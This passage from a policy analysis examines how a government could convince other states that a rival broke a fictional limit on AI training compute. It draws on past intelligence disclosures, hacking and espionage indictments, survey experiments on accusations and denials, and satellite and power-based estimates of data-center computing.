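|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | About five years from the first complaint to Russia to the full public account | Public before the White House had planned, while Russia was still developing the weapon | More than five and a half years after the alleged test |
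| Detail released | The missile's name, its designer and how Russia arranged the tests | The type of weapon, and later the orbit of a related satellite | Date, time, place, magnitude and method of concealment |
| Independent checks | Dutch intelligence, and later its reported use in Ukraine | The satellite's orbit | Seismic records and commercial images |
| Result | All NATO allies agreed, but Russia kept the missile | 13 votes for a general rule, and a Russian veto | Outside experts remained unsure, and the two countries held talks |

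The public could check more about the Chinese test than about the missile, yet the missile accusation won much more support. Public data helped little in the Chinese case because a small nuclear test, a chemical explosion and perhaps even a minor earthquake could all have produced similar signals. Better instruments might eventually help tell these causes apart. According to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026), the United States set off chemical explosives underground on September 30, 2026, to improve its detection of small nuclear tests.

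In the missile case, the useful check came from a government that could consult its own secret sources. A could try the same with the Orrin laboratory by asking an ally to look for the training run before A says anything in public. But the ally would need its own intelligence on B's AI laboratories, and perhaps few states collect any.

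## Criminal indictments as published evidence

A government can also publish its case against a rival as criminal charges. Since 2014, US prosecutors have charged hackers they link to the governments of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Most of these charges are indictments, meaning accusations that a grand jury of ordinary citizens has approved. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) counted 24 such cases against 93 people. Police had arrested only 6 percent of them, and most of the rest will probably never stand trial.

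### From secret tip to public charge

An investigation may begin with an intercepted call, but courts often cannot admit intelligence as evidence. Investigators therefore look for the same facts in material a court will accept, such as a victim's computer logs or an email company's records. If they also hid the original tip from the court, this would be parallel construction. Hackers often rent servers in the United States to disguise where they are, and the FBI can get a copy of such a server with a warrant.

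*Attribution by Indictment* (Keitner 2019) explains that prosecutors seeking an indictment must believe they have enough admissible evidence to win a conviction. They then need at least 12 members of a grand jury to find probable cause, a much lower standard than the proof beyond a reasonable doubt required at trial. The grand jury meets in secret and normally hears only the prosecution.

Under originator control, prosecutors also need an intelligence agency's permission to use information it gave them. If the information comes from surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general must approve it before prosecutors can use it in a criminal case. An agency can ask prosecutors to cut a detail or keep the charges sealed, and readers never learn what prosecutors removed.

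An indictment also sounds more certain than an intelligence report. Keitner notes that analysts may qualify their conclusions, whereas prosecutors state theirs as fact. An indictment based on the fictional Orrin report would give the size of the run but leave out the caveat that both sources might depend on one memo.

### If the accused appears in court

A defendant who does appear in court can demand the government's evidence, including secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024), the law on such cases must protect national security without denying defendants information that might clear them. It must also deal with "graymail," in which a defendant demands barely relevant secrets, hoping the government will drop the case.

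Under the Classified Information Procedures Act (1980), prosecutors can ask the judge for permission to remove classified details from the documents they give the defense, or to provide a summary instead. Defendants must give notice before using classified information themselves. The judge then holds a hearing, which may be closed, to decide what is relevant and admissible. Prosecutors can offer an unclassified substitute, and the judge must accept it if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make his defense. If no substitute is good enough, the attorney general can block disclosure, but the judge may then dismiss some or all of the charges.

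An indictment can backfire on the government if the defendant contests it. In February 2018, a grand jury charged a Russian company, Concord Management and Consulting, with funding an online campaign to influence American politics. Prosecutors probably expected nobody to answer the charges, but Concord hired American lawyers, pleaded not guilty and demanded evidence. In March 2020, weeks before the trial, prosecutors dropped the case against Concord. They said that a trial risked exposing sensitive investigative methods and that a decision about classification had weakened their proof. A rival accused over AI could do the same at little risk by having a company fight the charges through lawyers while its employees stayed at home.

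### Five Chinese officers, 2014

On May 1, 2014, a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398, part of the Chinese army, for hacking five companies and a labor union. The government made the charges public later that month. *United States of America v. Wang Dong* (2014) included photographs of the five officers and placed their unit near 208 Datong Road in Shanghai.

Some of the evidence in the indictment was already public, although it looked like the product of deep access. The security company Mandiant had described the unit and its building in February 2013. Bloomberg reported that Wang Dong had signed malicious code with his nickname, UglyGorilla, and left the initials "UG" in the logs of thousands of computers.

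The indictment also listed 13 web domains that the hackers had used to control infected computers, so any company could search its own records for them. At one firm that managed such domains, the hackers usually switched them on when Shanghai offices opened and off at lunchtime, at the close of business and over the weekend. This schedule suggests that the hackers had office jobs, but it doesn't identify their employer or prove that they worked in Shanghai, because Singapore, Taipei and Perth are in the same time zone.

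The best sign of inside knowledge was the prosecutors' claim that the unit had assigned one of its programmers, Huang Zhenyu, to work for a state-owned company, for which he built a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries. The victims could hardly have learned this from their own logs, and outsiders could not check it.

### Twelve Russian officers, 2018

In January 2017, US intelligence agencies published their conclusion that Russia had interfered in the 2016 presidential election, but released little of the evidence for it. On July 13, 2018, a grand jury in Washington indicted 12 officers of Russia's GRU. *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018) described the officers' jobs, their office buildings and some of their internet searches.

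On June 15, 2016, according to the indictment, GRU officers logged in to a server in Moscow and searched between 4:19 and 4:56 p.m. for phrases including "some hundred sheets" and "think twice about." At 7:02 p.m., a blogger called Guccifer 2.0, who claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker, used those phrases in his first post. American spies may have been watching the server, or an American search company may have kept a record of the searches and the address they came from. The FBI could have obtained such a record by court order. The GRU would have had to consider both possibilities.

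The indictment also traced the hackers' bitcoin payments. Around February 1, 2016, an email account they used for payments received a request to send 0.026043 bitcoin to a specific address. A matching payment soon appeared on bitcoin's public transaction ledger. Prosecutors said the hackers had used the same pool of bitcoin to pay for the server that hosted DCLeaks, a website publishing stolen emails, and for an account later used to log in to Guccifer 2.0's Twitter page.

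| Detail | What outsiders could check | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 13 domains (2014) | Whether their own computers had contacted them | That the five officers used them |
| Secret database (2014) | Nothing | The whole claim |
| Searches before the blog post (2018) | The wording and time of the post | That GRU officers had made the searches |
| Bitcoin payment (2018) | Whether the ledger contained a payment of that amount | The email requesting it, and who controlled the account |
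| Names, ranks and buildings (2018) | Some names and addresses, in Russian records | Which officer did what |

These checks were weaker than they look, because the blog post and the bitcoin ledger had been public for two years and a dishonest government could have invented searches and an email to match them. Twitter, the hosting firms and the hacked organizations were a better safeguard, because they had their own records and any of them could have contradicted a false account.

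### What charges add without a trial

Witnesses before a grand jury testify under oath and can go to prison for lying. A spokesman such as Ned Price, who described Russia's alleged plan for a staged video in 2022, faces no such penalty. But a foreign government cannot read the testimony, and would have to rely on the United States to prosecute American witnesses for perjury. Preparing for a trial may be a more useful check on the government's claims, because prosecutors have to name particular people and say what each of them did.

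An indictment still gives the reader only one side. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage* noted that an indictment is "merely an accusation." Nobody has cross-examined the witnesses or offered an innocent explanation for the evidence, and no jury has decided whether to believe it.

The few cases that reach court have had different outcomes. Canadian police arrested Su Bin, who owned a Chinese aviation technology company, and he pleaded guilty to US charges over the theft of sensitive data. In a case against a group of Chinese steel companies, the Justice Department dropped 15-year-old espionage charges a few days into the trial, as Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial* reported. A foreign government has no good way to tell from a new indictment whether the case will end in a conviction or dropped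 charges.

### Effects on hackers and on other governments

China called the 2014 charges "deliberately fabricated" and withdrew from a joint working group on cyber issues. But in September 2015, the American and Chinese presidents announced an agreement that neither country would hack the other's companies for commercial secrets. *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?* (Hinck and Maurer, 2019) notes that some analysts credit the indictment with leading to the agreement. Reported Chinese thefts fell after 2014, but Keitner considers the cause unclear. The agreement had broken down by late 2018.

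The evidence that indictments deter hacking for long is weak. The security company CrowdStrike reported that hacking by the indicted states showed "no signs of diminishing," according to Federal Times (2019). Experts interviewed for TechTarget's *Nation-state hacker indictments* also saw no reduction in attacks, although some thought that hackers found their work harder after being publicly named. A later U.S. Department of Justice indictment accused the Chinese company i-Soon of hacking at the direction of Chinese security agencies until about 2023. This evidence doesn't show how many attacks there would have been without the charges, but based on it, A has little reason to expect that indicting B's engineers would stop a training run.

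Indictments may work better on allies. When the United States charged members of APT10, a Chinese hacking group, in December 2018, the other four Five Eyes countries published statements of support at about the same time. They already shared intelligence with the United States, so the indictment may have given them something to cite in public rather than changing their minds.

The best evidence that indictments persuade comes from the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures. The FBI quickly blamed North Korea, but many people doubted it. Keitner thinks detailed charges against a North Korean programmer in 2018 ended these doubts. But by then almost four years had passed, and North Korea had been blamed for other large attacks, which must have made the accusation easier to believe. The published research seems to contain no good test of whether an indictment has ever persuaded an undecided state.

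### Linwei Ding and Google's secrets

Linwei Ding's case was the first AI-related economic espionage case to reach a verdict, so a jury has tested the accusations in his indictment. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding, an engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages about the chips and software that the company uses to train large AI models. While employed there, he founded an AI company in China called Zhisuan. A jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an entity it controls.

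The evidence of theft came largely from computer records that prosecutors could show in open court, so the case could go to trial. The evidence of a link to the Chinese state was much weaker. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government." Prosecutors cited his application to a Chinese government talent program and his plans to work with two state-controlled entities.

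But most of the evidence about those plans dated from September and October 2023, months after Ding had finished copying the files. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports that, at a hearing, Judge Vince Chhabria found it very hard to infer from this evidence what Ding had intended in April. Prosecutors argued that Ding had conceived the plan as early as May 2022. Chhabria had ruled before the trial that they did not have to prove China had sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News.

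On August 20, Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence and upheld the seven theft convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He later sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, and Ding is appealing. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to the theft (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

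A foreign government that repeated the FBI official's words in January would have repeated a claim that the court later found unproven. If Ding had stayed in China, Chhabria would probably never have examined the evidence, and the accusation would still look as strong as the one against the 12 Russian officers.

The case established that one engineer stole valuable designs, but it revealed little about AI development in China. Ding told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, but founders often promise investors more than they can deliver.

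### Chip smuggling

Prosecutors have also charged people with sending AI chips to China in violation of US export controls. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions charges against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China and the detention of an Nvidia employee in Taiwan in a smuggling investigation.

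Customs forms, invoices and seized chips make good evidence because a court can examine them without learning about any secret source. They show that chips were sold or shipped, but not what anyone did with them. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the $160 million in the Hao Global case would buy about 5,300 chips. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they would need about 540 days to reach the fictional limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. The $160 million also includes chips that the smugglers only tried to export. So even a large smuggling case might account for only a small part of the computing power behind a secret run.

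### Why prosecutors could not charge the run itself

The 2014 charges covered hacking, identity theft and the theft of trade secrets, all with American victims, and the smuggling cases involved goods under American export controls. A developer that trains a large model in its own country, on chips and data it obtained lawfully, commits none of these crimes. US law does not seem to criminalize training runs based on their size, and even if it did, prosecutors would need a reason to apply it to foreigners working abroad.

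An international training limit would not change this automatically, because a treaty normally binds governments rather than engineers. U.S. prosecutors could still charge Orrin's suppliers with smuggling or its staff with stealing an American model. Such a case could help show that Orrin had the means for a large run, but the size of the run might never come up in court.

A treaty could require each member to make oversized runs a crime at home, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical weapons. B would then have a duty to prosecute Orrin. But B's officials would have little reason to prosecute if they had approved the run themselves, as Reyl's call to the deputy minister suggests.

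## Why other states discount what they are shown

Even if A obtains every permission, hides its source well and chooses a sensible channel, an undecided government may not believe it. That government has good reason to give A's evidence less weight if it distrusts A or knows that A would gain from the accusation.

### How trust changes the effect of an accusation

Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, modeled how a listener should react to an accusation. She starts with some probability, p, that the accused is guilty. She also remembers the accuser's record, in which it was right a times and wrong b times. After hearing the accusation, she should put the probability of guilt at:

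pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The term pa represents the possibility that the accused is guilty, and (1 − p)b represents the possibility that the accused is innocent.

Suppose the foreign minister of an undecided state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B has broken the training limit. If she remembers A being right eight times and wrong twice, the formula gives 2.4 / (2.4 + 1.4), and her belief rises to 63 percent. If she remembers A being right four times and wrong six times, it gives 1.2 / (1.2 + 4.2), and her belief falls to 22 percent, which is worse for A than if it had said nothing.

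The ratio of a to b is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the accusation is true divided by its probability if the accusation is false. Here it is 4 for the trusted accuser and about 0.67 for the distrusted one. A ratio of 1 would leave the audience's belief in the accusation unchanged.

The listener also updates her opinion of A. She adds the new accusation to A's record and counts it as correct to the extent that she now believes it.

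| Listener | Belief that B is guilty | A's record of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts A, doubts B's guilt | 30% → 63% | 80% → 78% |
| Trusts A, suspects B | 70% → 90% | 80% → 81% |
| Distrusts A, doubts B's guilt | 30% → 22% | 40% → 38% |
| Distrusts A, suspects B | 70% → 61% | 40% → 42% |

The listener in the top row changes her mind about B but trusts A slightly less, because A's claim surprised her. A famous mistake can also count as much as several ordinary ones. If she counted the false claims about Iraq as six errors, a record of eight right and two wrong would become eight right and eight wrong, and she would learn nothing from the next accusation.

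### The same accusation from two accusers

Chaudoin and Lim tested the model in October 2024 on 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, none of which had joined the sanctions against Russia. Everyone read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022, and a control group read nothing else. A second group also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes. A third group read the same accusation, attributed to the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for such crimes. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that Russian leaders had committed war crimes.

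The control group's average was 68.7. The American accusation lowered it by 2.1 points, and the ICC's accusation had almost no effect. People in all four countries trusted the ICC more than the United States, but by very different margins. In Turkey the average trust score was 54.6 for the ICC and 36.3 for the United States, while in India the scores were 72.8 and 67.7.

The averages hide differences between groups. Chaudoin and Lim grouped people by whether their trust in the accuser and their prior suspicion of Russia were above or below their country's median.

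| Participants | Effect of the US accusation | Effect of the ICC accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher trust, doubted Russia's guilt | −0.3 | +2.8 |
| Higher trust, suspected Russia | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Lower trust, doubted Russia's guilt | −3.2 | −0.8 |
| Lower trust, suspected Russia | −4.4 | −3.0 |

Only the American effects of −3.2 and −4.4 are statistically significant by the usual standard, although the ICC's +2.8 and −3.0 come close and clearly differ from each other. The pattern mostly fits the model. The main exception is that the American accusation did not persuade even the doubters with higher trust in the United States. Some of them may not have trusted the United States much, since a Turkish participant could be above the median with a fairly low trust score.

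The effects were also far smaller than in the worked example, probably because the accusations were already familiar. The ICC had issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023. An accusation about a secret training run would be new to almost everyone, so it might change opinions more, in either direction.

Making the accusation lowered trust in the United States by about 1.5 points out of 100 and raised trust in the ICC by about 1.8. The model does not fully explain the difference, because both told people the same thing. Chaudoin and Lim suggest that people assume a court has weighed the evidence before it speaks, but do not assume the same of a government.

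This is good evidence that the accuser's reputation matters, but weaker evidence of how much A's documents would persuade. Participants read a one-sentence accusation, with no photograph, intercept or analysis to judge. They were also members of the public, whereas a foreign ministry may have its own intelligence and can question the accuser. The American accusation also had no clear overall effect on support for sanctions or for aid to Ukraine, which is usually what an accuser wants to change.

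### The motivated accuser

Diplomats may suspect that A would accuse B whether or not the accusation was true, because slowing B down would help A's own AI companies. Few would reason like the listener in Chaudoin and Lim's model, who takes an accusation from a usually wrong accuser as a sign that the opposite is true.

Suppose the minister thinks there is a 95 percent chance that A would accuse B if B were guilty, and a 60 percent chance if B were innocent. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.6, so the accusation raises her belief that B is guilty from 30 to 40 percent. She can think this even if she believes A rarely lies about other subjects, as long as she thinks A would be tempted to lie, or to believe weak evidence, about this one.

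To raise her belief to 63 percent, as the trusted accuser did, A would have to convince her that if B were innocent, A would accuse it no more than about 24 percent of the time. The short public statement about the Orrin laboratory would do little to convince her, because A could have written it just as easily if B had kept to the limit.

On the same assumptions, the minister would learn more from A's silence than from its accusation. A would stay silent 5 percent of the time if B were guilty and 40 percent of the time if B were innocent, so silence would lower her belief in B's guilt from 30 percent to about 5 percent. In practice she should read less into it, because A might know about the run and stay silent to protect its source.

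Bias of this kind can make an accusation nearly worthless as evidence of guilt, but it cannot turn the accusation into evidence of innocence as long as A is more likely to accuse a guilty B than an innocent one. This bias therefore doesn't explain why the American accusation lowered belief in Russia's guilt. Some participants may have disliked hearing it from the United States.

### Why denial works

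B's leaders already know whether the accusation is true, and they gain by denying it either way. If B would deny it 98 percent of the time when guilty and always when innocent, the denial should lower the minister's belief that B is guilty by less than half a percentage point.

Real people seem to give denials more weight than this. Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, asked Americans to read a fictional news report about an attack that sank two US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. Every version included evidence of who was responsible. Some participants read that the attacking country had admitted the attack, and others read that it had denied involvement.

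| Accused country and evidence | Participants | Fall in support for escalation after a denial, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Iran: independent observers said the ships looked Iranian | 954 | About 14 points |
| Qatar: independent observers said the ships looked Qatari | 477 | About 20 points |
| Iran: witnesses, satellite images, several governments' intelligence and press investigations | 492 | Under 3 points |

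The last effect was too small to be statistically significant. A denial therefore seems to have little effect on support for action when there is strong evidence from several sources. But Bloch and McManus acknowledge that they gave participants more evidence than the public usually gets.

Doubt about who was responsible explained more of the effect than either concern for America's reputation or a sense of insult. It accounted for about a third of the fall in the first Iranian case and 60 percent in the Qatari one, perhaps because a denial from a friendlier country seemed more plausible. Bloch and McManus did not test people in other countries, but expect doubt to affect those people at least as much, since they may welcome an excuse to stay out of the dispute.

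These results probably overstate what B would gain, because the comparison was with an open admission, and B would be unlikely to admit that it had broken the limit. An earlier experiment by other researchers, about an explosion at a NATO base, found no significant difference between the effects of a Russian denial and an admission.

*Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt, 2025) used a more realistic baseline, in which the accused government declined to comment. The study asked roughly 2,800 Americans about an unnamed country accused of invading a neighbor or imprisoning its opponents. A denial reduced respondents' willingness to punish the country by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The effect disappeared when a UN expert body then said that physical evidence and witnesses confirmed the accusation.

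Excuses were harder to answer. Some participants read that the government admitted the act but argued that special circumstances, such as terrorism, justified it. This reduced support for punishment more than a denial did, and a UN reply only partly reversed the effect. Claiming that the law itself was obsolete had no clear effect. B might therefore do better to admit the run and say it was for testing defenses against dangerous models than to deny it.

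Morse and Pratt repeated the experiment with 285 current or former government officials. Few other studies have tested anyone but ordinary citizens. The results were similar, although the effect of denial was less certain. Officials from countries such as India, Nigeria and Pakistan seemed more receptive to denials, and those from richer Western countries to excuses, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Only about 2 percent of the officials contacted took part, and more than half of the sample was American.

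### China's replies over Volt Typhoon

A rival can also respond with accusations of its own. In May 2023, the Five Eyes countries said a hacking group they called Volt Typhoon was working for the Chinese state and targeting US critical infrastructure. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, a state cybersecurity agency, answered with three reports in 2024.

The first, *Volt Typhoon* (2024), appeared on April 15. It called the evidence against China insufficient and said the hackers looked more like a criminal gang that extorts ransoms. It also claimed that American agencies had invented the story to get more money from Congress, and that Microsoft and other companies wanted government contracts. China was thus defending itself by questioning its accusers' motives. An agency's wish for a bigger budget is a reason to check its evidence, but it does not show that the evidence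 is false.

The center also cited research by Western security companies, which made its report look less like a Chinese government claim. One of those companies, Trellix, objected that the center had misrepresented such research, according to The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research*. Few readers of the original report are likely to have seen the objection.

A second report followed in July. Check Your Fact's *Beijing Claims ‘Volt Typhoon’ Is A US Disinformation Campaign* (2024) quotes Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, who said that the first report had "revealed the scandal" and that the new one had revealed more. In its October *Spokesperson’s Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up* (2024), the ministry referred to the two earlier reports as if they had settled the matter. All three reports came from the same state center, so the later ones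 added little independent support to the first.

The third report, on October 14, was mainly a counter-accusation. Its stated purpose was to disclose American spying on "China, Germany and other countries," according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2024). *China's Influence Ops*, an analysis by the American security company SentinelOne, noted that the report used earlier French and German intelligence about US spying. SentinelOne thought the aim was to distract Europeans from recent cases of Chinese espionage. The choice was shrewd because a German reader who remembered the American spying could accept that part of the report without trusting China.

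Kenya's national broadcaster carried a story by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, titled *Report reveals more conspiracies behind U.S. “Volt Typhoon” misinformation campaign*, which called the affair a "political farce" staged by Washington. The story reached an audience outside the U.S. and Chinese camps, but no published evidence shows whether it persuaded anyone there.

China has also attacked the American record directly. When the State Department accused it in 2023 of spreading disinformation, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that the United States had publicized "evidence" in the past to wage wars of aggression, according to JURIST's *China rejects US State Department report alleging Chinese support* (2023). In Chaudoin and Lim's model, this reply adds to the accuser's count of errors but does not address the new evidence.

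Survey experiments suggest that counter-accusations work even on the accuser's own citizens. In *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*, Chow and Levin (2024) found that counter-accusations reduced Americans' approval of US positions and their support for punishing the other country. They worked best when they cited similar and recent American misdeeds. It mattered little which country made them, and American replies often failed. Distrust in undecided states may have a similar cause. In the four countries Chaudoin and Lim surveyed, people who thought it more likely that the United States had broken the laws of war also trusted it less.

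B's most effective reply might therefore be that A recently conducted a large secret run of its own. If it did, A should expect B to say so and have an answer ready before publishing anything about Orrin.

### When secrecy makes evidence look better

However, *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) found in three experiments about US foreign policy that people valued information more when they believed it was secret. In the first experiment, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the others, participants rated government documents as higher in quality when the documents seemed secret, and rated decisions more favorably when they were based on secret information.

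*Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, a New York Times article by researchers about their own experiments, reports that people rated otherwise identical information as more accurate and reliable when it was labeled secret. One experiment used real policy papers from 1995 about stopping a sale of fighter jets between two foreign countries.

*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments in which messages from unnamed officials raised support for a government's covert action more than messages from named officials did, apparently because people inferred that the action was succeeding.

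The experiment with the policy papers does not show that A can persuade an undecided state by stamping "secret" on its report. Participants could read the documents and judge their content, whereas the public version of the Orrin report gives readers almost nothing to judge. The experiment also tested how people react to secrets in the making of US foreign policy, not how a foreign government reacts to a rival's secrets. A reader who trusts an agency may assume that it classified a document because the information was good, while one who distrusts the agency may assume that it is hiding how weak the information is.

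The effect is more likely to matter in a private briefing. An allied minister who sees a marked document in a guarded room may be more impressed than the contents justify. That would help A win the minister's support, but it would also make both governments more likely to miss a mistake.

### Declassifying documents on television

On July 16, 2026, Donald Trump announced in a televised address that he was declassifying intelligence documents about threats to American elections. The White House put the documents online while he was speaking. Trump said they showed serious weaknesses in election systems, and Scripps News journalists were still reviewing them that evening (*President Donald Trump claims new documents show widespread vulnerabilities*, 2026). He also said that China had obtained the data of 220 million American voters, and he urged Congress to pass his elections bill, the SAVE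 America Act (Rice, *Trump Declassifies Intelligence Documents, Says China Hacked 220 Million Americans Voter Data*, 2026).

If a foreign government thought the president would probably have made the same speech even if the evidence had been weak, the speech should have changed its opinion very little. The claim about China may still be true, and a president can have a political motive for releasing accurate information.

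In an article republished by Columbia Gorge News, Brian O'Neill argued that declassification changes who may see information but does not determine whether it is true, current or typical of what the agencies know. He advised readers to check whether the government has also released the caveats and later reports needed to judge a document. If officials use a document to challenge an existing assessment, he would also want to see why analysts had accepted or discounted that document.

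O'Neill contrasted a rushed release with the release of intelligence before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. He took part in the 2022 effort while working at the CIA, and wrote that officials had "compressed, not abandoned" the normal review, which is partly meant to keep the context that stops a document from misleading the public. His role gives him a reason to defend that effort. His questions are still useful for judging both cases, and the 2022 releases would not pass all of them, because officials published few of the caveats or conflicting reports behind their claims.

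There seems to be no published study of how the July release affected opinion abroad. The release could damage trust because Trump also accused the intelligence agencies of suppressing reports about the threats. His accusation gave foreign governments a new reason to distrust either the agencies or the White House, depending on whether they believed him. Either reaction would make it harder for Washington to persuade them with its next disclosure about China.

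## What could be shown about a rival's AI training

A doubtful foreign minister could easily check some evidence about the Orrin laboratory, such as photographs of its data center or tests of a model it had released. But neither would show how large the secret training run was. The best evidence of its size would be a call between managers, an engineer's account or files from Orrin's network, and A would risk losing the source if it showed her any of these.

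### Photographs, heat and electricity

AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a large data center usually has a lot of cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, describes in its *Methodology* how it recognizes data centers in commercial satellite photographs. Its analysts look for cooling fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or a factory.

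Photographs can also expose false statements. On April 21, 2025, the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared this with a photograph from 18 days earlier, in which even the foundations were unfinished. Similarly, if B said that Orrin's building would not open until next year, pictures of finished cooling equipment would cast doubt on the claim. Pictures from A's spy satellite would be riskier to publish than commercial ones, because they could show B how much detail the satellite captures.

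Thermal images can show whether equipment is running, which ordinary photographs rarely do. They served as evidence in two disputes over xAI's data centers. In April 2025, environmental lawyers commissioned a flight over the company's site in Memphis. According to Gas Outlook, the thermal images suggested that 33 of the 35 gas turbines there were running, although xAI had applied for permits for only 15. For *'A different set of rules'*, Floodlight later used a thermal drone to examine turbines that powered a second xAI data center. ABC 17 News, which ran the story, reported that several experts had analyzed the images and that 15 turbines without permits were running. Readers could also check public records, which showed that at least 18 of the site's 27 turbines had run since November.

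A could not fly a drone over B's data center without permission, but it might be able to buy a thermal image of it from HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can distinguish details about 3.5 meters across.

Electricity records would show how much power the site used and for how long. Some utilities publish such figures, as the one in Memphis did for xAI. If A's readings were unpublished, B would look for whoever had supplied them. The readings might also have another explanation, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use power at a steady rate day and night. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would probably be difficult to tell from power consumption what AI chips were doing if a state was trying to deceive the observer.

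### From a photograph to a number of operations

A photograph can still give a rough upper limit on the size of a run. Suppose one of B's data centers appears to have a 100-megawatt (MW) power supply. Cooling and other equipment use some of this. Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak demand is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times what its computing equipment needs, which would leave 71 to 83 MW for computing. The calculation here uses 80 MW.

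The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that went on sale in 2022, needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and network. The site could therefore run about 57,000 of them. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total would be:

57,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is twice the fictional limit of 10²⁶. The assumed speed is about a fifth of the H100's theoretical maximum in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format that Epoch AI thinks most leading developers use for training. Chips fall short of their maximum partly because they spend time waiting for data.

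Newer chips do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI expresses a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its maximum speed. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimated that a Google site in Nebraska had 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 MW of electricity for computing. It projected 904,000 on 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028, which would be four and a half times the capacity on two-thirds more power.

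The next table applies both ratios to B's data center and adds a low and a high case. Epoch AI thinks 80 percent of its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the low case uses 57 MW and the high case 112 MW.

| Case | H100-equivalents | Useful operations per second, each | Total in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 57 MW, H100 chips | 41,000 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
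| Original: 80 MW, H100 chips | 57,000 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 80 MW, Omaha's 2026 chips | 67,000 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 80 MW, Omaha's projected 2028 chips | 183,000 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ |
| High: 112 MW, projected 2028 chips | 256,000 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

The highest total is about 12 times the lowest. Much of the difference comes from the type of chip, which satellite images cannot show, so A could narrow the range considerably if it knew which chips Orrin had bought.

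The power estimate can also be badly wrong if analysts misidentify the cooling equipment. Epoch AI's estimate for one Google building in Omaha almost exactly matched the cooling capacity in a permit. But Epoch AI once calculated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Permits and company statements often help Epoch AI catch such errors in the United States, but B might not publish either.

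Even a perfect estimate would show only what the site could do. In the original case, the 57,000 chips would pass the limit after 51 days if they all trained one model. If Orrin used half of them to answer customers' questions, the run would take 102 days to pass it. If Orrin used all of them for customers or for many small experiments, it would never break the limit. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* notes that the same sites may experiment with, train and deploy AI models.

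A photograph of a large data center is therefore weak evidence of a secret run. Suppose B would have such a site with 95 percent probability if guilty and 80 percent if innocent. The photograph would raise the minister's belief in B's guilt from 30 percent to only about 34 percent. She could learn much more from a picture of a small site. If Orrin had only 10 MW and H100 chips, a run of 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about five years, and she could reasonably conclude that A was wrong or that the run was somewhere else.

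### Chip purchases

Purchase records would show what kind of chips Orrin owned and how many, and the minister could compare them with the photographs. The 100,000 chips in C's trade records would need about 140 MW for computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives 1.3 as the typical ratio of a site's total power to its computing power, so Orrin would need about 180 MW in total. If the photographs suggested a site with about that much power, the trade records would be more believable.

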